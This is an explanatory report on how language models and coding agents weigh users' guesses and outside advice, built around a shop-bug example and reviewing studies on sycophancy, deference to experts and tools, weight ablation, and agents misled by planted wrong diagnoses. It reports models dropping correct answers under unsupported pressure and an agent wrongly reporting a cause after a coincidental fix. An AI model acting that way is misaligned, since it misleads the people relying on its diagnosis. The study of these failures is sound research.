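Few agents will have 20 past faults to look at, and short records can mislead. Someone who is right half the time has about a 6% chance of being right four times in a row. The record should also cover similar faults, because an owner who is good at spotting payment problems may know nothing about caches.

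### Explanations, vocabulary and job titles

A user who explains how a fault happens gives the agent something to check. Alaboudi and LaToza tested such explanations by giving some participants two possible causes, one right and one wrong, with advice on how to test each. Participants fixed the fault in 16 of 20 sessions with these suggestions and in 11 of 20 without help. When the researchers instead gave them two code locations, one of them right, participants succeeded in 13 of 20 sessions, which was not reliably better than no help. A user who says "The cache keeps old prices after an update" should therefore help the agent more than one who says "It's somewhere in the cache code".

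This shows that explanations help the person who receives them, but not that people who give explanations are more often right. A detailed explanation can be wrong. One participant wrote that a program had defined its stored data in the wrong place and so lost the function for updating it. The hypothesis was technical, specific and easy to test, but the real fault was in how the program handled a click.

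Vocabulary is a less direct sign of whether a user is right. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students ask a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rate their own expertise on each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). A language model then estimated each rating from the question's wording and the student's typing rhythm, using ten rated questions from the same student as examples. Its estimates were off by 0.40 points on average, or 0.49 when it used the wording alone. Always guessing "novice" would have been off by about 0.95, because half of the ratings were 1.

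So a message contains clues about how expert its writer feels. But Park and colleagues didn't test whether the students who sounded expert were right, and they warn that novices may borrow technical terms while experts may simplify their questions to save time. They add that a person's expertise can vary from question to question within the same subject. A developer who built the shop's payment page may never have touched its cache, so the agent should judge what the user knows about the suspected part rather than their overall expertise.

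A job title has the same weakness, and the agent usually can't check it. Professional skill clearly matters. Böhme and colleagues first tried out their tasks on five students who had rated themselves advanced or expert in the programming language. The students fixed about one fault each in a day, while the professionals in the main experiment averaged more than one an hour. Afterwards the students said they had overestimated their skill. The professionals had at least a 90% success rate in earlier freelance jobs, so they had a record as well as a title. A title without a record probably deserves more weight than the students' self-ratings, but no study here measures how much.

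### Confidence and doubt

Confidence was informative in Böhme and colleagues' experiment. Practitioners who gave the usual diagnosis rated their confidence at an average of 3.7 out of 5, against 2.4 for those who gave a different one. But the practitioners had just spent half an hour examining the code, so they had good grounds for judging their answers. An owner who writes "It's definitely the cache" after one look at an error page has much less evidence.

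An admission of doubt may tell the agent more than a claim of certainty. In Knottnerus and colleagues' study, only 2 of the 23 women who said they didn't know whether they had an infection had one. "Don't know" was about 17 times as common among women without an infection as among women with one. Most of the other women said yes, which is why yes had an L of only 1.4. The shop owner's "I think" is harder to interpret, because some people write it out of politeness when they are certain. If the owner adds, "but I'm really just guessing", the agent should believe them and keep L close to 1.

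## How language models weigh what a user says

If the owner's guess about the cache deserves a likelihood ratio, L, of 2, the agent in the example with three possible causes should raise the cache's probability from 15% to 26%. If the agent raises it to 47%, it has treated the guess as if L were 5, and it will rate starting with the cache as highly as starting with the pool. If the agent leaves the probability at 15%, it has ignored something the owner knew. An observer can therefore work out how much weight a model gave to a claim by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the claim.

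The three positions depend on this comparison in different ways. Hiding the owner's guess makes sense if models give such guesses far too much weight. If models weigh them roughly correctly, the agent can read the guess right away and use it to reorder the tests.

### Comparing three versions of the same question

Atwell and colleagues test whether a model's probability estimate shifts more when an opinion comes from the user than when it comes from a third party, a stranger identified only by a first name. They also ask for the same probability with no opinion in the question, which shows how much weight the model gives to the stranger. The questions, such as how an unfinished negotiation will end or whether a custom would be acceptable in a particular country, have no certain answers.

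The average shifts convert into likelihood ratios:

| Model | L applied to a stranger's opinion | Extra factor for the user | L applied to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.92 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.96 | 3.20 | 3.19 |

The two small Llama models gave almost no weight to what the stranger said and a good deal to what the user said, although neither person offered a reason. That difference is hard to defend as a judgement about evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini gave the user only slightly more weight than the stranger.

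Atwell and colleagues also test whether a user's opinion moves a model's answer away from the probability its own estimates imply. Suppose a model estimates that a negotiation has a 40% chance of ending in a deal, and that the seller cuts the price in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. If the seller cuts the price, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a deal at 57%. If the model's answer is 70%, a user who adds "I believe they'll agree" will probably push it further from 57%. If the answer is 50%, the same remark may bring it closer, but for a bad reason. GPT-4o mini's typical error grew by about 10 percentage points where its answers had been too high and shrank by about 10 where they had been too low, so its overall error hardly changed.

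This standard's 57% figure leaves out the user's opinion, so even a perfect reasoner who gave that opinion some weight would appear to make an error. The comparison with a stranger also assumes that the user knows no more than the stranger. A shop owner does know more, so an agent should give the owner's opinion extra weight.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how far a model's answers shift with the user's attitude to a claim. They chose 349 factual claims on which an ordinary user is unlikely to have private information, wrote prompts from users ranging from sceptical to convinced, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Two language models then judged how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim. A score of 20 means that a model's answers move about a fifth as far as the user's attitude, measured in log-odds. Since the users supplied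 no evidence, a good score is close to zero.

In conversation, the leading models scored between about 0 (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, the scores rose to between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. If a user goes from undecided to 90% sure, a score of 28 corresponds to an L of about 1.9, and a score of 70 to an L of about 4.7. An L of 4.7 is nearly enough to make the cache the leading hypothesis in the shop example. An agent may therefore question "I think it's the cache" and still accept the same idea when the owner writes "Fix the cache problem".

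### Models also defer to textbooks, experts and tools

Shapira and colleagues tested how much of this deference depends on the user. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. Then they added a sentence supporting the wrong answer that another model had rated most plausible. The sentence came from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool that the model called.

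All of these sources led models to abandon right answers. The user had somewhat more influence than the friend but far less than the professor, the textbook or the tool. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

A user's report of the tool's answer swayed most models nearly as much as the same answer from the tool itself. If the owner writes "The monitoring page says it's the cache", an agent might therefore treat the sentence almost like a reading from the page. An agent that can open the page should do so, because the owner may have misread it.

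In another test, Shapira and colleagues described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose, as a reasonable person would. With ten possible answers, following a very accurate source can be correct even for a confident model. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 95% chance of being true and the source's answer 2%. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, it is 81 times as likely to name that answer when it is true as when the model's own answer is true. This makes the source's answer 1.7 times as likely as the model's. If the source is right only half the time, the factor of 81 falls to 9, and the model should keep its answer.

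The same model would be justified in switching because of a user's opinion only if the user were right about 84% of the time. A user who writes "I believe the answer is..." gives no sign of being that accurate.

Models might also agree with users to please them. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could reply, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. In both, they told the models that the score would depend only on factual correctness. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both conditions. The models had understood the arrangement, because they answered questions about it and used it in a separate game where the best move depended on whether the user would receive the message.

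This result counts against the idea that models calculate what will please the person reading. It doesn't rule out the possibility that training rewarded a model for agreeing with users so often that it now agrees out of habit, even when no user is present.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a failure of something useful, revising answers in light of new information. On this view, a sycophantic model updates on the user's words as it would on any other text in its context, but gives them too much weight. In a comparison of two Claude models, the one that adopted the user's suggestion less often also adopted a credible source's suggestion less often. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's only 27% of the time, against 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

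These percentages don't show which model reasons better, because on half the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. A model would therefore have ended with half its answers right whether it followed every suggestion or ignored them all. Opus 5 looks far better if only deference to users is counted, but Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between users and credible sources, with a gap of 20 percentage points against 6 for Opus 5.

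Similarly, models instructed to resist the user also became less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools, although the instructions mentioned only the user. An agent told to resist the shop owner could therefore also give less weight to the results of its own cache check.

### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

A correlation between two kinds of deference doesn't prove that they have a common cause, so Shapira and colleagues examined the weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers, in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce sycophantic answers and disturb ordinary ones. They then set to zero 1,000 weights that seemed to matter for sycophancy, leaving alone those that mattered most for ordinary answers.

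When the user suggested a wrong answer or expressed doubt, Llama gave up a right answer in 57.4% of cases. Removing the 1,000 weights lowered this to 37.5% and left the model's scores on reading, general knowledge and programming about the same. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random had no effect.

The researchers chose the weights without using examples of experts, textbooks or tools, but the models became less responsive to those sources as well. In Llama, the pull of a user's wrong answer, measured in log-odds, fell by 35%, while the pull of a reliable source's right answer fell by 53%, so the treatment reduced useful updating more than the fault it was meant to correct. The result was better in Qwen, where the falls were 42% and 25%. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only reliable sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection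 with new examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights.

A third is a substantial overlap, but it leaves room for separate mechanisms, and Kumar and Chopra (2026) found evidence of them in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They compared a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" with a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same answer. Each produced a pattern in the model's internal activity, called a direction, which they identified and removed. In Qwen3.5, removing the source's direction cut agreement with the wrong source by about 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by 17. Removing the user's direction cut agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42.

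Two other models showed the same preference, but the results for a fourth were inconclusive. The two studies used different models and methods, so they may both be right that deference to users partly overlaps with deference to other sources. If so, developers could in principle reduce one without losing much of the other, although Shapira and colleagues regard doing so as an unsolved problem.

Their tests also included users who gave an argument containing no facts the model could check, such as that the wording of the question ruled out the other choices. Qwen2.5 abandoned a right answer in 38% of cases when a user only insisted on another one, and in 72% when the user added such an argument. For Llama, the rates were 85% and 90%. A good explanation from the owner deserves weight because the agent can test it, but small models, at least, also respond to sentences that only look like explanations.

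### How sure the model was to begin with

The same claim should have different effects on a confident agent and a doubtful one. With L = 5, a cause at 15% rises to 47%, while a cause at 1% rises only to about 5%. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, therefore measured how certain seven models were before putting pressure on them. They asked each question up to 100 times and called a model certain on that question if it always gave the same answer. In a new conversation, they let the model answer, offered it another option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between the two.

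| Questions | All models, certain | All models, unsure | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The percentages show how often models switched to the wrong option. Guo and colleagues use "pure sycophancy" for switching when the model was certain, and argue that earlier studies exaggerated it by including cases in which the model was unsure. They also found that GPT-5.4 switched more often when it already considered the suggested answer plausible. That finding and most of the extra switching by unsure models are consistent with Bayes' rule.

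The label "pure sycophancy" may be too strong, because in the main test the model was only asked to consider another option, and nobody claimed to believe it. A model can also give the same wrong answer 100 times, so consistency doesn't guarantee that it should keep its answer. Still, it is worrying that in 29% of cases, models abandoned a diagnosis they had given every time just because someone had mentioned another.

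An agent that has just started to look at the shop is unsure whether the pool, the library or the cache is at fault. The owner's guess should therefore change its probabilities more than it would after an hour of testing, and these results suggest that it will. They don't show whether the change will be the right size, because Guo and colleagues didn't say how reliable the suggestion was.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model, usually Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then showed it an answer supposedly from another language model and told it how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The researchers made up the adviser so that they could control whether it agreed with the model. They compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal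 observer, which applies Bayes' rule exactly.

Opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice only 1.1 times as far. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. An ideal observer would drop to 63% and keep the answer. A model that moves 2.58 times as far drops to about 37% and changes its answer.

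An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two possible answers does no better than chance. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with the model, the model usually changed its answer unless it had been at least 77% sure. This is one of the clearest errors in the research on deference, because the model had been told how accurate the adviser was.

The figures above come from trials in which the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. When the model could see that answer, it changed its mind after opposing advice in 39% of cases instead of 85%. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it had learned nothing new. This error partly offset the model's tendency to overreact to opposing advice. After such advice, the model was about 30 points underconfident when its answer was hidden and about 9 points overconfident when it was visible.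 GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed both tendencies.

Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would be harder to sway if it wrote down its ranking before reading the owner's guess, because it could still see that ranking afterwards. This could help or hurt its diagnosis. But in their study the advice came from a language model and the answers were single letters, so the size of the effect may be quite different when the advice comes from an owner and the answer is a list of probabilities.

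### Does it matter who the expert is?

Users often say who they are or whose opinion they are passing on. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how such labels affect the medical diagnoses of seven models on 1,035 cases. Each model received the findings over several messages and gave a diagnosis. It then received a wrong diagnosis, attributed either to several experienced clinicians or to several neighbours without medical training, and could reconsider or decline to answer.

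The clinicians did more harm in every model. Final accuracy was between 4.6 and 38.2 percentage points lower after their advice than after the neighbours'. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy without advice | After neighbours' wrong advice | After clinicians' wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
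| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |

These models hardly responded to the neighbours. MedGemma and Med42, two models adapted for medicine, responded far more strongly to the clinicians than the general models did. When MedGemma-27B switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the clinicians' diagnosis, it switched to theirs in 97% of cases.

The two messages differed in more than the speakers' profession. The clinicians had "independently reviewed this case" and "concluded" what the diagnosis was, while the neighbours only "think" so. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a control with GPT-5-mini in which they changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% when the source was described as clinicians and 71.8% when it was described as lay people. This 6.9-point gap is about half the 14.1-point gap in the main comparison, so the label mattered for this model, and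 the rest of the wording probably did too. Nobody ran the control on the medical models, which had the largest gaps.

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attributed answers to people at several levels of expertise. Wrong answers lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on medical questions by about 2 percentage points when attributed to the least expert people and by about 36 when attributed to the most expert. Right answers similarly helped more when attributed to people with more expertise. High-level experts also made the model more confident in its mistakes, so an owner couldn't rely on the model's tone to spot them.

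In all these tests, the expert is someone other than the user. Guo and colleagues describe one experiment as a test of the user's perceived expertise, but the message reports the view of an attending physician or a panel of economists. People who claim expertise for themselves seem to have less influence. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had users state a wrong answer and introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced users such as professors. When the user claimed no expertise, the seven models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. The claimed level of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. The models' internal activity patterns for beginners and professors largely overlapped.

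Those were small models, several of them weak even in 2025, and newer ones may pay more attention. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which users' roles or greater certainty made models more sycophantic. But Kumar and Chopra's larger and more recent models were also mostly swayed more by a "verified source" than by a user who claimed to be an expert. The source's note overturned between 45% and 88% of right answers in seven of the eight models. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted both the source and the user.

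If these results hold for agents, the owner would have more influence by writing "Our developer says it's the cache" than by writing "I'm the developer, and I think it's the cache". That difference would be hard to justify, because the agent can verify neither sentence and the second at least comes directly from the person who knows the code.

### Which of these shifts are errors?

Most of these experiments measure the harm done by deliberately wrong advice. A model that gives clinicians' advice more weight than neighbours' will lose accuracy in these tests, but it might gain accuracy in a hospital, where experienced clinicians are usually right. Fang and colleagues' own results suggest this. When they described panels of five clinicians who disagreed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64% if one clinician supported the right diagnosis and 90% if four did.

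Following the clinicians can be reasonable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives its own diagnosis a probability of 73% and the clinicians' diagnosis 9%. If the clinicians would name their diagnosis 85% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when the model's diagnosis is true, then hearing them name it makes it about twice as likely as the model's. If neighbours named the same diagnosis instead, and would do so 20% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when the model's is true, the model's diagnosis would still be four times as likely. The model should follow the clinicians but not the neighbours, even though both happen to be wrong.

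The clinicians' advice would deserve less weight if they had seen only the model's own findings, though their skill would still count. The same is true of a user's guess based on a log the agent has already read.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave models advice that was right half the time, so on yes-or-no questions it carried no information overall. When nine experts unanimously gave a wrong answer to a reading question, four models agreed with them 36.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.0% when nine other language models gave the wrong answer. The models got about 11% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the advice did not cause all of this agreement. Agreeing with the experts may also have been rational, since nine experts rarely agree by accident in daily life, and the models received each question separately and had no way to detect that these experts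 were guessing.

A shift in a model's answer is more clearly an error when the model had the information it needed to avoid it. Gemma 3 had information showing that its adviser was no more accurate than a coin flip, and it often gave in anyway. The small Llama models had equally little reason to believe the stranger and the user. In tests by Botas and colleagues, rephrasing a question as a task added no evidence but made every model more accommodating. A model can also err by keeping its answer, as when it rejects a correct one from a reliable textbook.

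None of these experiments gave the user an observation that the model lacked, such as a price on a customer's receipt. They are therefore better evidence that models give too much weight to unsupported claims than evidence of how models treat an owner who knows something they don't. The safest inference for the shop is that the agent shouldn't rely on its immediate reaction to "I think it's the cache", because it can use its tools to compare the prices.

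## What a right or wrong lead does to a coding agent

An agent that can compare the cached prices with the database doesn't need to decide beforehand how far to trust the owner. If the cache is healthy, the agent can move on to the pool. People who want to test the user's hypothesis first therefore expect a wrong guess to waste ten or fifteen minutes, and the probability-to-cost rule rests on the same assumption. Their critics doubt that the agent will always move on.

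Coding agents are a better test of this than models that answer questions. An agent can read the code and run the program, and the project's own tests show afterwards whether the repair worked. Question-answering experiments can't settle the matter because the models in them mostly had nothing to check.

### What a correct cause adds

Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with and without a description of what had caused each fault. Another agent had written the descriptions after reading the reference patch, the project developers' own fix. That agent was instructed to explain why the program failed without saying where or how to repair it.

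Luna fixed 73.4% of the faults on its own and 77.8% when given a description of the cause, a gain of 22 tasks. With direct clues to the fault's location removed from the issues, Luna's unaided success fell to 68.4%. Adding the description raised it to 75.4%, which more than made up for the missing clues. The description also cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by about a quarter.

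| Tasks | No lead | Correct location | Correct cause | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| The same, without location clues | 68.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (issues with images) | 33.3% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro (larger repairs) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

In three of the four rows, the cause helped more than the location did, probably because agents are already good at finding the right place. In the study's main experiment, agents without a lead opened a file that needed changing in at least 88.6% of runs. On SWE-bench Pro, the cause added only six repairs among 221 faults. Luna tried each task once, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

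A shop owner can't write descriptions like these, because the person who wrote them had seen the answer. An unexplained guess such as "I think it's the cache" contains much less information, even when it is right, so it will probably help less.

### When every suggested location is wrong

The main experiment consisted of 16,248 repair runs by three models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J, a collection of 854 faults in Java programs. Shi and colleagues used six published tools for fault localization, which means finding where a fault lies in a program's code. They added each tool's list of suspicious locations to the task and compared the result with a run without the list.

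With the lists, the success rate fell in 17 of 18 combinations of model, tool and task collection. The changes ranged from -4.45 to +0.40 percentage points, and none was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Sometimes every file on the list was wrong. Agents then began with one of those files in 34.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination. Of the agents that did, between 34.8% and 95.9% later opened or edited a file that the developers had changed. Some of these percentages rest on very few cases, so it helps to add up the counts for each model:

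| Model | Reached a correct file after starting at a wrong one | Success without the list | Success with a wrong list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 65.4% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 93% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 45% | 34.2% | 29.8% |

The last two columns cover nearly twice as many cases, because they include every list that named no correct function or other piece of code, even if it named a correct file. For the three models together, a wrong list lowered success from 58.2% to 53.9%. The drop in percentage points was about the same for each model, although Gemini recovered from a wrong list only half as often as the others. Gemini failed on most of these faults even without a list, so it had fewer repairs to lose. With a wrong list, it made 13% fewer repairs than without one, compared with 5% fewer for Luna and 6% fewer for DeepSeek.

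Some losses were much larger. Luna's success rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1% on 106 faults when it was given one tool's wrong lists. It fell by 13 percentage points on 91 faults where another tool listed the right location, but not first.

Shi and colleagues read 40 of the runs in which the tool had suggested a wrong location. In 23 of them, the agent made its main change at that location, and 9 of those repairs passed the tests. In the other 17, it made the change elsewhere, and 13 passed. Agents left the wrong code by following calls from one function to the next, by finding evidence against the suggested explanation, or by returning to the clues in the original issue. The agents that left may have had easier faults to fix, so leaving the suggested code doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference.

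"Wrong" here means only that the developers made their repair elsewhere, so a repair in the "wrong" place can still work, as nine did. When the same model fixed the same fault more than once, its repairs changed different files in about a tenth of cases.

It is harder to say how much extra work a wrong lead causes, because the token averages include faults for which the list was right. On average, the lists reduced the tokens spent on the repair itself in 16 of the 18 combinations, by up to 31.3%, and never raised them by more than 9.8%. The total rose in 13 combinations once the tokens used by the tools were included, but a user's guess doesn't require those extra tokens.

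The wrong locations came from tools and the correct causes from reference patches, so both are only stand-ins for a user's hypothesis. Shi and colleagues also never gave an agent a wrong *cause*, which would be the closest match to a shop owner's mistaken diagnosis.

For Luna on SWE-bench Verified, wrong locations lowered success by about 7.7 points, while correct causes raised it by 4.4. If a user's hypotheses had the same effects, they would have to be right more than about 64% of the time to improve Luna's success rate. Even at the last stage of Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, only 39% of programmers' hypotheses were right. The 64% figure is a rough estimate, because it compares causes with locations and the wrong locations came from faults that were hard to find. It also assumes that the agent receives the lead as part of its task. An agent that gave the lead only the weight it deserved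 might lose less from a wrong one.

### Wrong diagnoses in the user's words

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a user's hypothesis in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They had seen agents follow the theories people add to fault reports, even when the theories were wrong.

One such report concerned scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had asked it to average a score over some of the categories in the data, but it averaged over all of them. The user thought this happened whenever the selection included category 0. In fact, the function ignored the selection altogether. The agent wrote a special rule for selections that included category 0 and left the real fault in place.

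To study such mistakes, Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least three of five models had solved. They had a language model write a plausible but wrong diagnosis for each task and added it to the issue. An agent then worked on each task until it was ready to act. The researchers froze the run at that point, asked other models for the next step, and had a judge model decide whether those models had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

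In one run, the agent had already seen that a function could handle a type of data, but it still accepted the planted claim that this type was causing the problem and added an unnecessary fix. In another, the agent read the code identified in the diagnosis as the cause, saw nothing there that could produce the fault, and then checked how the program created the object.

Models took a clearly misled step in 20% to 49% of the cases in this part of the benchmark, leaving out two models with incomplete results. That score also covers faulty instructions for tasks on websites, so it doesn't show how often the planted diagnoses misled the models. The judge model's ratings matched those of human raters only about 76% of the time. The tested models are now old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the strongest). A misled step also doesn't mean the task failed, because the agent might have run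 a test afterwards and revised its conclusion.

More recent models failed some repairs because they followed misleading hints. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 try 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times each. The models failed in 243 of the 900 runs, and the researchers traced each failure to its main cause. They attributed 27 failures (11% of failures and 3% of all runs), nine for each model, to hints in the issue or old to-do comments in the code. Because every model tried every task three times, as few as three tasks could account for all 27.

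Their main example again comes from scikit-learn. One of its functions tries out different thresholds for deciding whether a score counts as positive, and adds an extra threshold above all the scores so that the resulting curve starts at zero. The user who reported the problem didn't want thresholds above 1 when the scores were probabilities, and suggested capping them at 1 as "a potential workaround". Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cap into its repair. The developers instead set the extra threshold to infinity, which is higher than any score. Gemini's repair didn't always do what the user had suggested, because the extra threshold still went above 1 whenever the highest score was exactly 1.

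The user had called the idea only a potential workaround, a hedge like the shop owner's "I think", and the model built it in anyway. But the hint proposed a repair rather than a cause, so it is closer to "try emptying the cache" than to "I think it's the cache". The researchers didn't run the tasks without the hints, so Gemini might have failed on this one regardless. They also examined only failures, so their count leaves out every hint that helped.

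### Why some agents don't recover

A wrong lead does lasting harm if the agent stops looking elsewhere. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 120 real faults in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agents had to identify the code responsible for each failure but not repair it. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, found 86.1% of the files at fault but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks of code.

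One of the faults was in ZooKeeper, a service that helps groups of servers stay in agreement. The user's description of the symptoms was enough to mislead several agents. The user reported trouble during the election of a lead server, so these agents went straight to the folder that handles elections and agreement, where they put together a coherent but wrong explanation. The real cause was four lines in a shutdown routine elsewhere, which kept outdated data. GPT-5.3-Codex began two runs with almost the same searches, but in one it also searched for "shutdown" and found the fault.

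The researchers call this "tunnel vision". Of the 124 runs they could trace, only 26 (21%) ended with a diagnosis outside the first two files the agent had opened. That figure exaggerates the problem, because many agents started in the right place. Of the 80 successful runs, 71 ended in one of those two files. The failures are better evidence of tunnel vision, since 27 of the 44 unsuccessful runs also ended there.

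Other agents notice that something is wrong but keep repairing the wrong thing. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive mistake typically at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The most common mistake, in 31% of failures, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one run, the agent got an error saying that `sudo`, a program for running commands with extra privileges, couldn't be found. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and created the folder in the wrong place.

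Once a run could no longer succeed, 24% of the agents spent most of their remaining steps trying to fix a problem they had misdiagnosed. These agents accounted for 39% of all wasted steps, with a median of 21 wasted steps each. In the shop example, such an agent might change one cache setting after another while the pool keeps running out of connections.

Zhao and colleagues also found that agents typically had only one step to correct a decisive mistake. This finding partly reflects hindsight, because they counted a run as unrecoverable when the agent didn't recover afterwards, which doesn't prove that it couldn't have.

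Agents made mistakes in successful runs too, recovering from at least one error in 71% of them. The median recovery took five steps. Warnings appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents acted on them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The wrong assumptions in this study were usually the agents' own, so it shows how agents get stuck but not how often a user's wrong guess is the cause.

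An agent can act on a warning only if it gets one. In many SWE-bench tasks, the agent can write a short script that reproduces the fault and run it again after the repair. Failures in distributed systems are often hard to reproduce, and the agent then has to judge its diagnosis from logs and code. Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that some agents gave up on testing even when they could run the system, because they tried to recreate the whole incident instead of checking one part of it.

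Monitoring the run with a second model doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the beginnings of runs and classify whether each run was already lost. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

Without a test, the agent can at least check whether its diagnosis explains every step from the fault to the symptom. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026), a study of failures in cloud systems, required agents to give these steps along with the suspected component. In the shop example, the agent can check each step of "the cache holds an old price, the database rejects it, and the order fails." If the failed orders carried current prices, the first step is false and the agent should look elsewhere.

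### When a wrong lead costs minutes and when it costs the task

A wrong lead that costs the task can look like a saving at first. In a small pilot, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave a repair agent a good diagnosis, a bad one or none for the same six faults, with three attempts each:

| Diagnosis supplied | Attempts that changed the faulty code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 18 | $2.02 |
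| Bad | 0 of 18 | $1.54 |
| Good | 9 of 18 | $1.34 |

The bad diagnosis cut the cost of the work by about a quarter, presumably because the agent searched less, but no attempt changed the faulty code. Someone looking only at the cost would have thought the diagnosis had helped. Six faults are too few for a precise estimate, and changing the right code doesn't guarantee a correct repair.

In the shop, a wrong guess should delay the agent by only minutes if it can compare the cached prices with the database, knows beforehand what a healthy cache would look like, and still considers the pool and the library possible causes. Under these conditions, a capable model will usually abandon the wrong guess, as Luna and DeepSeek did in most of their runs.

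Even then, the expected loss of time is greater than the time spent on the check. Suppose the shop loses four hours whenever the agent fails to find the cause and the developer has to take over. If a wrong guess lowers the agent's chance of success by 4 percentage points, as the wrong lists did on average, that adds about 10 minutes to a 15-minute check. A 12-point drop, as in Luna's worst result with wrong lists, adds about 29 minutes. The probability-to-cost rule leaves out this added time unless the agent counts it as part of the time for the test.

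The danger is greatest when the agent changes something before checking the diagnosis and the change appears to work. Suppose it empties the cache and the next 50 orders all go through. At the shop's failure rate, that would happen 36% of the time even if emptying the cache had fixed nothing. The agent may then report that the cache was to blame and stop, and the owner will find out that the bug is still there only when customers complain again.

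## Whether an agent can resist wrong diagnoses and still accept right ones

The shop owner needs an agent that accepts right diagnoses more readily than wrong ones, so a useful experiment has to include both.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 case records published in the New England Journal of Medicine between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these have settings for how much they reason before answering, so they tested 21 configurations in all.

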